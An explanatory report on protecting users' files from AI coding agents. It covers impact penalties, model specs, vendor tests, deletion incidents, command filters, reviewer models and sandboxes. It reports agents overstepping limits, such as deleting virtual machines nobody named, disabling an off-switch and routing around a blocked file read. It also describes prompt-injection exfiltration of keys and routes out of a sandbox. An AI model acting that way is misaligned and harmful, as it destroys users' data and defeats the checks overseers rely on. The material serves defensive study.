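Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. R is the reward for the actual task. The designer also supplies n auxiliary goals. For auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The vertical bars give the size of a change, so gains and losses count equally. Scale makes the result independent of the units used to score the goals. The designer chooses the weight λ, which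 is zero or more, to set how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can delete either a cache of temporary files or the user's photos. The auxiliary goals are printing an album, editing a video and writing a letter. The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns give the adjusted reward for a single step.

| Action | R | Q album | Q video | Q letter | Penalty | R_AUP, λ = 1 | R_AUP, λ = 2 |
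|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the cache | 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Delete the photos | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The scale is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20. Deleting the photos changes the album value by 10 and the video value by 1, so the penalty is 11, and with λ = 1 the reward is 1 − 11/20 = 0.45. Deleting the cache earns a higher reward, so the agent does that instead. If there were no cache, an agent with λ = 1 would delete the photos, since 0.45 is more than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. With λ = 2, it would leave the disk full, because deleting the photos would earn 1 − 2 × 11/20 = −0.1.

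Deleting the cache carries a small penalty even though the extra space helps with the video. Turner and colleagues penalise gains in what an agent can do because they also wanted to discourage it from avoiding shutdown, which produces such a gain.

The method was tested in five tiny grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. An ordinary learning agent failed in three of the worlds, while an agent that used the penalty and planned nine steps ahead got the best possible result in all five. A version that compared only the next step disabled its own off-switch, because the consequence came too late to affect the penalty. Random auxiliary goals worked surprisingly well, and as few as five were enough.

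The method is hard to apply to a laptop. The learning agent had five actions and 6,000 practice runs, whereas the files on a disk can be in more states than any table could hold. The agent would also have to practice on disposable copies, which don't contain the user's own files. Random goals are probably less useful on a laptop too, because most laptop tasks don't depend on a particular photo album, whereas almost every goal in a small grid depends on being able to move around. The designer would have to choose goals that reflect what users value, so part of the problem of listing what they value would return.

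The penalty also depends on the agent correctly predicting the effect of its action. If the agent mistakes the home folder for a temporary one, it will calculate a penalty close to zero for deleting it.

### Written instructions for current models

Developers of today's agents mainly rely on a long written description of the behaviour they want, and train the model towards it. OpenAI (2025) does this with its Model Spec, whose 27 October 2025 edition distinguishes errors about the goal from errors in carrying it out. Deleting files because of a misread request is an error about the goal. To reduce such errors, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. To reduce errors in execution, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds.

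In a March 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI adds that an agent is expected to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. These demands conflict when the missing detail is which files to delete, because asking every time is tiresome for the user, but an agent that never asks will eventually delete the wrong ones.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document from Anthropic for its Claude models, puts safety before helpfulness, and defines safety as not undermining human oversight. On long unsupervised jobs, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for instance by making choices that people can reverse. It also wants Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

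Instructions written in prose can cover situations that nobody thought to list. A model can infer that a folder called "wedding" probably matters, even though no `dont-disturb` rule would have mentioned it. But nobody can prove that a model will follow such instructions, and public complaints include 38 cases in which an agent ignored one.

OpenAI has tested how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The test covered only text conversations and left out the sections on agents, which OpenAI plans to add. The scores therefore give little indication of whether a model controls the side effects of its commands.

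Labels on tools could supply some of the missing information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes how the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, lets a tool's supplier mark it as read-only or destructive. Under the standard, these labels are advisory, and they are of little use for a shell because the same tool can list a folder or erase it.

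### How OpenAI tests for destructive actions

Developers publish some safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers Sol, the most capable of three models, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In one test, a model is given a task in a workspace where testers have placed a user's changes and data so that the model is likely to overwrite them. The "avoidance only" score measures whether the user's material survives, and the combined score also requires the model to complete the task correctly.

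| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and correct work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of attempts, failures rose from 12 to 17 in every 100, an increase of about 40%. The comparison may not be quite even, because OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those instructions, partly so that the model could work more independently.

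The combined score is needed because an agent could avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing. Sol both finished the job correctly and kept the user's material in fewer than half of the attempts. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often damage occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI also tested whether models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that call for confirmation. In a separate test, OpenAI treated needless requests for permission as avoiding work. Developers therefore have to train models not to ask too often or too rarely, and training too hard against one can cause the other.

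### An independent test of side effects

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduced SABench, a test built by researchers at four universities and medical centres in Macao, China and the Netherlands. The test contains 201 jobs involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each job contains a trap, such as an ambiguous request, a wrong target that looks right, or an opportunity to do more than the user asked. Fixed rules, rather than a model, check the record of the agent's actions to determine whether it achieved the goal and whether it did anything unauthorised.

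Eleven leading models from several makers each attempted every job, for a total of 2,211 runs. In 15.2% of them, the agent took an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the other traps. Judging by these rates, ambiguous requests made up a little over a fifth of the jobs but caused more than half of the violations.

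Among models that completed a similar share of jobs, some caused such damage up to 4.7 times as often as others. A buyer who compares agents only by how much work they finish could therefore unknowingly choose a much riskier one. Every job had a trap, so the rates are higher than in normal use, and sending an email to the wrong person is a different mistake from erasing a disk. Still, errors were concentrated in ambiguous requests, which agrees with the study by Jones and colleagues, where leaving details out of ordinary requests led to harm.

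### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions of July 2026

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), and released the model generally on 9 July. The next day Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder, wrote that the model had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". His post reached 4.5 million views.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, an entry in a public register of harm linked to AI, gives the details as Shumer reported them. He was running Codex in Ultra, a mode that gives the agent a great deal of autonomy, and the job included a clean-up. A second agent, which the main one had started to review the work, got the location of the home folder wrong in its command and ran:

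`rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`

That path was Shumer's entire home folder. He stopped the process, but only after it had deleted most of his files.

Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his product's live database during what was supposed to be local testing. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, counted three developers with separate complaints by 15 July. One of them said the damage had begun after the agent finished the requested task. At that point, nobody had confirmed that the same fault caused all three incidents.

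Several commentators pointed out that OpenAI had published a warning before these losses. Its system card reported that Sol went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. To compare the models, OpenAI replayed the beginnings of real internal coding sessions and let each model continue them. Another model simulated the tools' responses, so the commands had no real effect. An automated monitor graded the continuations for severity.

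Sol more often took actions at severity level 3, which covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI said the absolute rates remained low. It attributed the behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish and its tendency to assume that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. It advised users to supervise the model, particularly on long jobs.

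One example in the card came from real use inside OpenAI. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published account. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It shut down programs that were running and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

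OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions, according to a 16 July statement by Thibault Sottiaux that Willison (2026) reproduced. It found that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access, without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. The model would try to change `$HOME`, an environment variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home folder.

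This mistake is easy to make in a shell. A change to `$HOME` affects only the current shell and programs started from it. If the agent changes `$HOME` in one shell and cleans up from a separate one, `$HOME` still refers to the user's own home folder. Guillemot lost his home folder in a similar way a month later, when a test reused a variable name in its clean-up step.

The explanation fits Shumer's report well, but it does not obviously account for the deletion of Lemos's live database, which a wrong value for the home folder would not normally cause. The phrase "most commonly" allows for other causes. OpenAI said it was adding safeguards.

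The warning in the system card was also less specific than some of the commentary suggests. The model overreached when it chose to delete virtual machines the user had not named, whereas Shumer's agent apparently tried to delete a temporary folder and got the path wrong. Training a model to respect the limits of a request would help with the first problem, but would do little to prevent mistakes made while trying to stay within those limits. OpenAI's overwriting test comes closer to measuring accidental loss, but it checks whether a model preserves changes in its workspace, so a model could pass and still misread `$HOME`.

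### How far trained caution can be relied on

Unlike other limits, training lets the model judge a command by its purpose, because the model has the user's request. Training also works in any harness and doesn't interrupt the user when it succeeds. It may be the only protection left for users who have turned off approval prompts and run the model without a sandbox.

Training and instructions lower the chance of a mistake but don't eliminate it. If, for illustration, an agent destroyed something irreplaceable in one session out of 10,000, someone who ran five sessions on each of 250 working days would have about a 12% chance of at least one such loss over the year. Halving that rate would reduce the chance to about 6%, which is a real improvement but still too great a risk to take with the only copy of a thesis.

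Users also can't assume that a newer model will be more careful. OpenAI's avoidance score was lower for Sol than for GPT-5.5. Adding a second model as a reviewer helps only if the reviewer cannot do the same damage. In Shumer's case, the reviewing agent had permission to delete files and ran the command itself.

Users can therefore reasonably rely on trained caution when a mistake would take a few minutes to fix, such as a badly renamed file with an earlier version in Git. If a loss would be permanent, they need a limit that still holds when the model is wrong about what its command will do. OpenAI's account of the July deletions supports this, since the model made the mistake, but that mistake could affect the home folder because there was no sandbox.

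## Approval prompts and command filters

Command filters and approval prompts are part of the harness, so they can stop a bad command even when the model has misjudged it. A filter checks the text of a command and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. An approval prompt shows the command to the user and waits for an answer. Most coding agents have both, but commands can get around the filters, and users approve nearly everything. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore begun using a second model to do much of the reviewing.

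### How the harness decides

When the model calls a tool, the harness first checks which tool it is. If the tool is built in, the harness applies the rule for the location of the file involved. The rule may allow the call, refuse it or leave the decision to the user.

If the call is a shell command, the harness compares its text with a list of patterns. Suppose the harness is set to allow `ls`, which lists files, and `find`, which searches for them, to refuse `rm`, which deletes them, and to ask the user about everything else. It then runs `ls Photos` at once, refuses `rm notes.txt`, and asks the user whether to run `python3 tidy.py`.

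At a prompt, the user can usually allow the command once, allow it and similar commands from then on, or refuse it. Allowing similar commands adds a rule to the filter, so a hurried click can affect later sessions. After a refusal, the harness sends the model a message that the command did not run, and the model can propose something else. In several reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the harness blocked an agent from reading a file with the built-in tool, and the agent then read it with the shell command `cat`.

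### Filter rules in six coding agents

The table shows the rules that Zhong and colleagues recorded for a paper presented in September 2026.

| Product | Built-in tools on files outside the project | Default shell filter | Rules that users can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | About 150 rules | Wildcards |
| Codex | Ask before reading, refuse to write | 120 rules | Prefixes |
| OpenCode | Ask | 10 rules | Wildcards |
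| Gemini CLI | Refuse | 75 rules | Regular expressions |
| Cursor | Allow | None | Wildcards, only to allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Refuse | 122 rules | Regular expressions, only to allow or refuse |

A prefix rule matches the beginning of a command, so a rule for `git status` also covers anything after those words. In a wildcard rule, an asterisk stands for any text. Regular expressions are a notation for more complicated patterns.

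The counts include both rules that allow commands and rules that refuse them, so a longer list is not necessarily stricter. Outsiders cannot check Claude Code's default list because Anthropic does not publish it. Copilot's filter is about 5,600 lines of code, no doubt partly because one shell line can join several commands and the filter has to find and check each one.

### Why the text is a poor guide to the effect

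The invented rules above would make mistakes in both directions.

| Command | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `ls Photos` | Allow | Lists the pictures |
| `find Photos -name "IMG*" -delete` | Allow | Deletes the pictures |
| `rm Photos/thumbnails.tmp` | Refuse | Would delete a file that the photo program can make again |
| `python3 tidy.py` | Ask | Depends on the script |

A rule against `find` with the `-delete` option would correct the second line, but there are many other ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues also list `unlink` and Python's `os.remove`. A script can contain any of these, and the filter won't find them in the command that runs the script.

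Refusing too much is also risky, because users respond by turning off the protection. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Users often undo the filter with rules they write themselves. Many allow every command that starts with `python` to avoid prompts about harmless scripts, but a Python script can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command and another 43% had one allowing an interpreter such as Python. Even if the last two figures are percentages of only the users who had written rules, more than a fifth of active command-line users had made the filter nearly useless.

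OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with every check switched off.

### The deleted family photos

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general desktop work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he gave it. The agent then deleted a folder holding all the photos his wife had taken with her camera over 15 years.

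Davidov attributed the loss to a step in which the agent was renaming things, not directly to the deletion he had approved. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent gave a similar explanation, saying that its script had run `rm -rf` on the existing photo folder, which it had mistaken for a separate, empty one. The agent's explanation is plausible but unproven.

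The photos were not in the Mac's Trash, because files deleted by a shell command do not go there. iCloud, Apple's online storage, had already copied the new folder arrangement, and Davidov's wife did not use Time Machine, the Mac's backup program. Apple support then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. He wrote that he was watching tens of thousands of files load, and later that he had worked out how to recover the photos. Neither article confirms that he got all of them back.

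Neither account makes clear whether the harness showed Davidov the fatal command. If it did not, his permission covered only the temporary files, and he had no chance to refuse the command. If it did, he could have caught the mistake only by noticing that a script deleted a folder and knowing that the folder was full. A prompt that named the photo folder and showed how many files it held would have made the mistake obvious. The safer command `rmdir`, which removes only empty folders, would also have revealed the mistake by stopping with an error.

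### How often users approve

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Users accept 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August announcement.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a careful user will approve about 99% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read some approval prompts more closely than others. But people also reject plans because they want the job done differently, so this is only weak evidence.

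Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for an experiment that they believed was a coding study. One approval prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people using their own computers, and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Still, testers refused the dangerous command less often as a session went on, which is what approval fatigue would produce. But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even at the start.

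Many users stop answering prompts altogether. The share of Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubles between new users and those with 750 sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

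Anthropic interprets this as supervisors moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Stepping in works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little help against a fast deletion, such as the one that removed PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model used only to decide whether to block an action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

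The harness still applies the user's own rules first, but auto mode sets aside any that would allow almost everything, such as the one for `python`. Built-in tools that only read or search run without review. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can check them with version control such as Git. This reasoning is weaker for a folder of family photos than for a programmer's code, because such folders rarely have version control.

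Other actions, including shell commands that no remaining rule covers, go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reasons through the action before making a final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user to step in. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the harness asked the user what to do next.

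The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not argue for its own commands, and so that text planted in a web page could not reach the classifier. But the classifier may therefore lack a fact it needs. In the junction deletion of September 2026, a classifier reading the clean-up script probably could not have told that folders in the test copy led to live files.

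OpenAI's auto-review, released for Codex in April 2026, checks fewer actions. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach, and actions inside it need no approval. When the agent asks to act outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides in the user's place. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives tool output and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but planted text can also reach it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

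A user can approve an action that Codex's reviewer has blocked, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account and may still block the action.

### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

A reviewer can mistakenly let a harmful action through or stop a harmless one. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It also stopped 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees.

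If the classifier reviews 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful, it catches 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 of the harmful ones on average and stops 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones. The table also shows the results if the classifier's quick first answer were final, and the same calculation for Codex.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first answer only | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
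| Claude Code, both steps | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Codex auto-review | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6 |

About five out of six actions that Claude Code's full check stops are harmless, because harmless actions are far more common than harmful ones. The check wrongly stops only one harmless action in 250. Its second step prevents about 800 false alarms but lets one more harmful action through. Most false alarms barely inconvenience the user, because the agent usually finds another way without asking her.

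The Codex row relies on an example from Trębacz and colleagues in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent did too much. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that people had approved, so it would stop about 6 of the remaining 710. In OpenAI's example, it refused seven requests, three of which led to a question for the user, compared with 720 questions under manual approval.

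The sum is right only if all ten harmful actions involve a request to leave the sandbox. Overwriting a file in the project folder does not, so the reviewer never checks it. If five of the ten were like this, the reviewer would catch four or five in total. The rows for the two products therefore do not show which is safer. Anthropic's figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 examples, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

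Both reviewers did far better than the paid testers. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had blocked. Late in a session, testers caught only 5% of harmful commands, or one in twenty.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

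Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against those models without it, so the reviewer had little room to improve the result. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was easier to mislead, and auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

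When Anthropic's classifier missed a harmful action, it had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Vague clean-up requests also led agents to delete too much in tests by Jones and colleagues, so a model that checks an agent's actions can fail on the same wording as the agent.

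### Prompts worth keeping

Some approval prompts are still needed even when a second model checks commands. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks each command, and it still recommends human review for important systems. Most people cannot check hundreds of commands that carefully, but they might check a few.

The obvious actions to require approval for are those that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a private document to a stranger. These seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its service for developers were irreversible, so prompting only for those would mean about 80 prompts in 10,000 actions. The estimate is rough because a model made it without access to everything the customers' systems did. A harness could prompt even less often if it counted a deletion as reversible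 whenever it had first kept a copy.

The wording of prompts has to change as well as their number, because many testers approved a dangerous command early in a session. For the photo folder, a useful prompt might read, "Permanently delete the folder 'photos', which contains 40,000 pictures and has no backup?" Anthropic's experiment did not compare wordings, so we can't tell from it how much such a prompt would help, but the user would at least have the facts she needs.

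For a simple command, the harness can collect those facts itself, for instance by counting the files that `rm` will delete or checking whether `mv` will overwrite existing files. A script is harder to assess because its effect may depend on conditions when it runs. The harness then has to confine the script, run it on a copy of the files, or state in the prompt that it cannot predict the result.

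Prompts also need someone to answer them. When Claude Code runs without a user interface and reaches its limit of blocked actions, it ends the job. This is inconvenient for someone who left the agent working overnight, but they can restart the job in the morning.

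## Sandboxes that confine an agent's commands

The user or the agent's maker sets a sandbox's limits before the agent starts, and the operating system applies them to every command, whether or not the model has understood the task. A sandbox therefore does not depend on anyone answering approval prompts.

### How the kernel refuses an action

To change a file or connect to another computer, a program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks only whether the user who started the program is allowed to do this. In a sandbox, it also checks a narrower set of permissions.

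Suppose the photo agent runs `python3 tidy.py` in a sandbox that permits changes only in Photos, and a mistake in the script makes it try to delete the user's tax return.

1. The harness starts Python with the reduced rights.
2. The script reaches the faulty line and requests the deletion of a file in Documents.
3. The kernel compares the file's location with the rights of the process and returns an error, such as "Operation not permitted". The tax return stays where it is.
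4. The harness passes the error to the model, which may try something else or ask for permission to work outside the sandbox.

The kernel receives the script's deletion request, whereas a command filter receives only the text `python3 tidy.py`. Any program the script starts inherits the same limits, so deleting with `rm` would also fail.

The kernel also follows a path to the actual file before it allows or blocks access. In the junction deletion of September 2026, a sandbox that allowed changes only in the test copy would have blocked the deletions in the live folders, if those folders lay outside the copy.

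### The tools on each operating system

On macOS, Seatbelt runs a command under a profile, a list of rules about which files and system functions the command can use. Apple has officially discouraged the use of Seatbelt since 2016, but the Chrome browser still relies on it, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026). Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use it too.

Agent makers combine several Linux tools to confine commands. Landlock lets an ordinary program give up access to folders and network ports, for itself and for everything it starts. Seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make, so it can block a whole type of action but can't block access to only certain files. Bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the filesystem, and the harness can leave whole folders out of that view. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, and Cursor uses Landlock with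 seccomp.

Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited coding agents. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* reports that Codex users on Windows at first had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or give Codex full access. OpenAI therefore built a sandbox that runs Codex's commands under separate, restricted Windows accounts and attaches an extra identity to those commands. A command can change a file only if both its account and at least one identity on a short list have permission. The extra identity, which is on that list, has permission only in the project and any other folders the user adds.

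The separate accounts also made it possible to block network access more reliably. An earlier version changed the settings that most programs use to find a connection, but a program could ignore them. Windows Firewall is more reliable, but it could not distinguish the agent's commands from the user's own programs while both ran under the user's account. Now a firewall rule blocks network traffic from one of the special accounts. However, installation is more complicated because it needs administrator rights and changes the permissions on some of the user's folders so that the new accounts can read them. Cursor avoids this work by running its Linux sandbox inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux system for Windows.

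### The default rules in Codex

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company chose its default rules. The table shows the defaults for a project that uses Git.

| Default rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the project folder | The agent can edit files without a prompt for every change | A mistaken command can damage those files |
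| Some folders inside it, such as `.git` and `.codex`, are read-only | The agent cannot directly change Codex's settings or the scripts that Git runs automatically | Saving a new version in Git needs extra permission |
| Commands can read most files the user can read | Compilers and other tools need files from outside the project | Files with passwords or access keys may be readable too |
| The network is off | A command cannot upload what it has read | Downloads fail, including packages the project needs |

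OpenAI protects the `.git` folder mainly for security, but the rule also helps after an accident. If a command deleted everything else in the project, the earlier versions stored in `.git` would survive, unlike in the junction deletion.

The third rule leaves the most exposed, because a photo agent under these defaults can still read the user's tax return. With the network off, a command can't upload the file directly, but the harness sends the command's output to a model on OpenAI's servers, so the contents of a file the agent opens can still leave the laptop. OpenAI accepts this because limiting commands to the project folder would break many ordinary jobs.

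NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks the rules similarly. NVIDIA's security testers consider it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project and writes to configuration files anywhere, but they only recommend blocking reads outside the project. A sandbox can also allow most reads but block the places where secrets are usually kept. The software company GitLab does this for the folder that holds SSH login keys, and Cursor lets users list files that its sandbox will hide from the agent. Neither method protects a password in a file that nobody listed.

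OpenAI gives an example of harm that remains possible under its defaults. Many projects keep their own copy of Prettier, a program that tidies the layout of code, inside the project folder, so an agent could put malicious code into it. Git often ignores the subfolder that holds such programs, so its list of changes might not show the alteration. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever she saves a file, the malicious code would run outside the sandbox with all her permissions.

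The sandbox limits what the agent's own commands do, but other programs may later run the files those commands have changed. Making configuration folders read-only blocks the best-known ways around the sandbox, but it cannot block all of them, because a coding agent's job is to write code that somebody will run. OpenAI relies on training to make the agent unlikely to use these ways around the sandbox.

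### Blocking the network

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a list of routine-looking instructions, one of which was to send the employee's cloud login keys to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little reason to treat them as suspicious. A sandbox that blocked the connection or hid the keys would have stopped every attempt.

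Turning the network off would also have saved PocketOS's database, but many tasks need the internet. For example, course slides from UT Austin warn students that package installs fail under Codex's default setting.

A common compromise is a list of permitted addresses. OpenAI uses one for its own staff, so Codex can reach the destinations they normally need, cannot reach those the company has blocked, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

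Anthropic now treats permission to reach an address as permission to use everything the service there can do. If a user permits a file-sharing site so that the agent can fetch a document, the agent can also upload documents to it, perhaps into a stranger's account. A rule could permit downloads and block uploads, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the sandbox would have to decrypt it first, and the programs inside would have to trust the sandbox as a go-between.

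Another method keeps the real access keys away from the agent. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox from Amazon's cloud division that gives the agent a placeholder for each registered key. When a request leaves the sandbox, a gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key. An agent that prints all its settings reveals only the placeholders for those keys. But the gateway cannot protect a stray key like the one at PocketOS if nobody has registered it.

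### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

The sandboxes in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor confine a process on the user's normal system, called the host. Stronger forms of separation share less with the host.

| Separation | What it shares with the host | What it protects | What work it prevents or hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed programs, most files for reading | Files outside the writable folders | Jobs that write elsewhere or need a blocked connection |
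| Container: a package with its own programs and files | Kernel, and any folders the user adds | All files in folders the user has not added | Jobs that use programs installed on the host |
| Virtual machine: a simulated computer with its own kernel | Physical hardware, and any folders the user adds | The same files, even if the agent gains full control of the inner system | The same jobs, with a slower start and more memory in use |
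| Dedicated computer | Usually the home network, and any online accounts the agent can use | Everything on the user's main computer | Jobs on files the user has not copied across |

The main reason to use a separate kernel is to contain hostile code. Processes on a computer, including those in containers, normally share one kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw in it may escape its sandbox. A mistaken `rm` does not exploit such a flaw, so a process sandbox blocks it as effectively as a virtual machine would. The simpler sandbox is therefore usually enough for a user who mainly fears accidents. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not count it among its mandatory controls.

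A virtual machine also helps with some of the rarer hardware risks. Its firmware is simulated, so a command like the one that bricked MSI laptops would normally erase only simulated data. The virtual machine gives less protection against drive wear, because whatever a program writes inside it still ends up on the real drive.

Makers of coding agents mostly avoid virtual machines on the user's computer because developers want the agent to use the tools they already have. OpenAI points out that many developers have customized their laptops over time, and that recreating that setup in a container takes work. Cursor rejected virtual machines on the Mac because they start too slowly and use too much memory. On Windows, OpenAI considered Microsoft's Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but the Home edition of Windows does not include it.

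Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, which is intended for office work. The company did not expect typical users to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. Commands run on a separate Linux system that contains only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder, not the user's login keys.

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user had no agent to help diagnose the problem. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop to the host but still ran its commands inside the virtual machine. The isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, though it can monitor the rest of the laptop. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity records afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as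 live monitoring.

Developers can now add a similar boundary to an existing coding agent. Willison (2026) released three prototypes in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. They send commands from Claude Code, Codex or Pi to a separate Linux system that can access only the folders and internet addresses the user permits.

A dedicated computer, such as an old laptop, protects local files best because the agent cannot delete a photo collection that was never on it. But the user has to buy or keep a second computer and copy files back and forth. A separate computer also does not protect online accounts. If the user logs in to her email on the old laptop, the agent can delete her messages.

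### What a sandbox costs in time

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a Linux sandbox from Landlock and seccomp and measured how quickly it started commands. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds to start, and the sandbox accounted for about 5 of those. Docker, the most widely used container program, took roughly 44 times as long, or about a quarter of a second.

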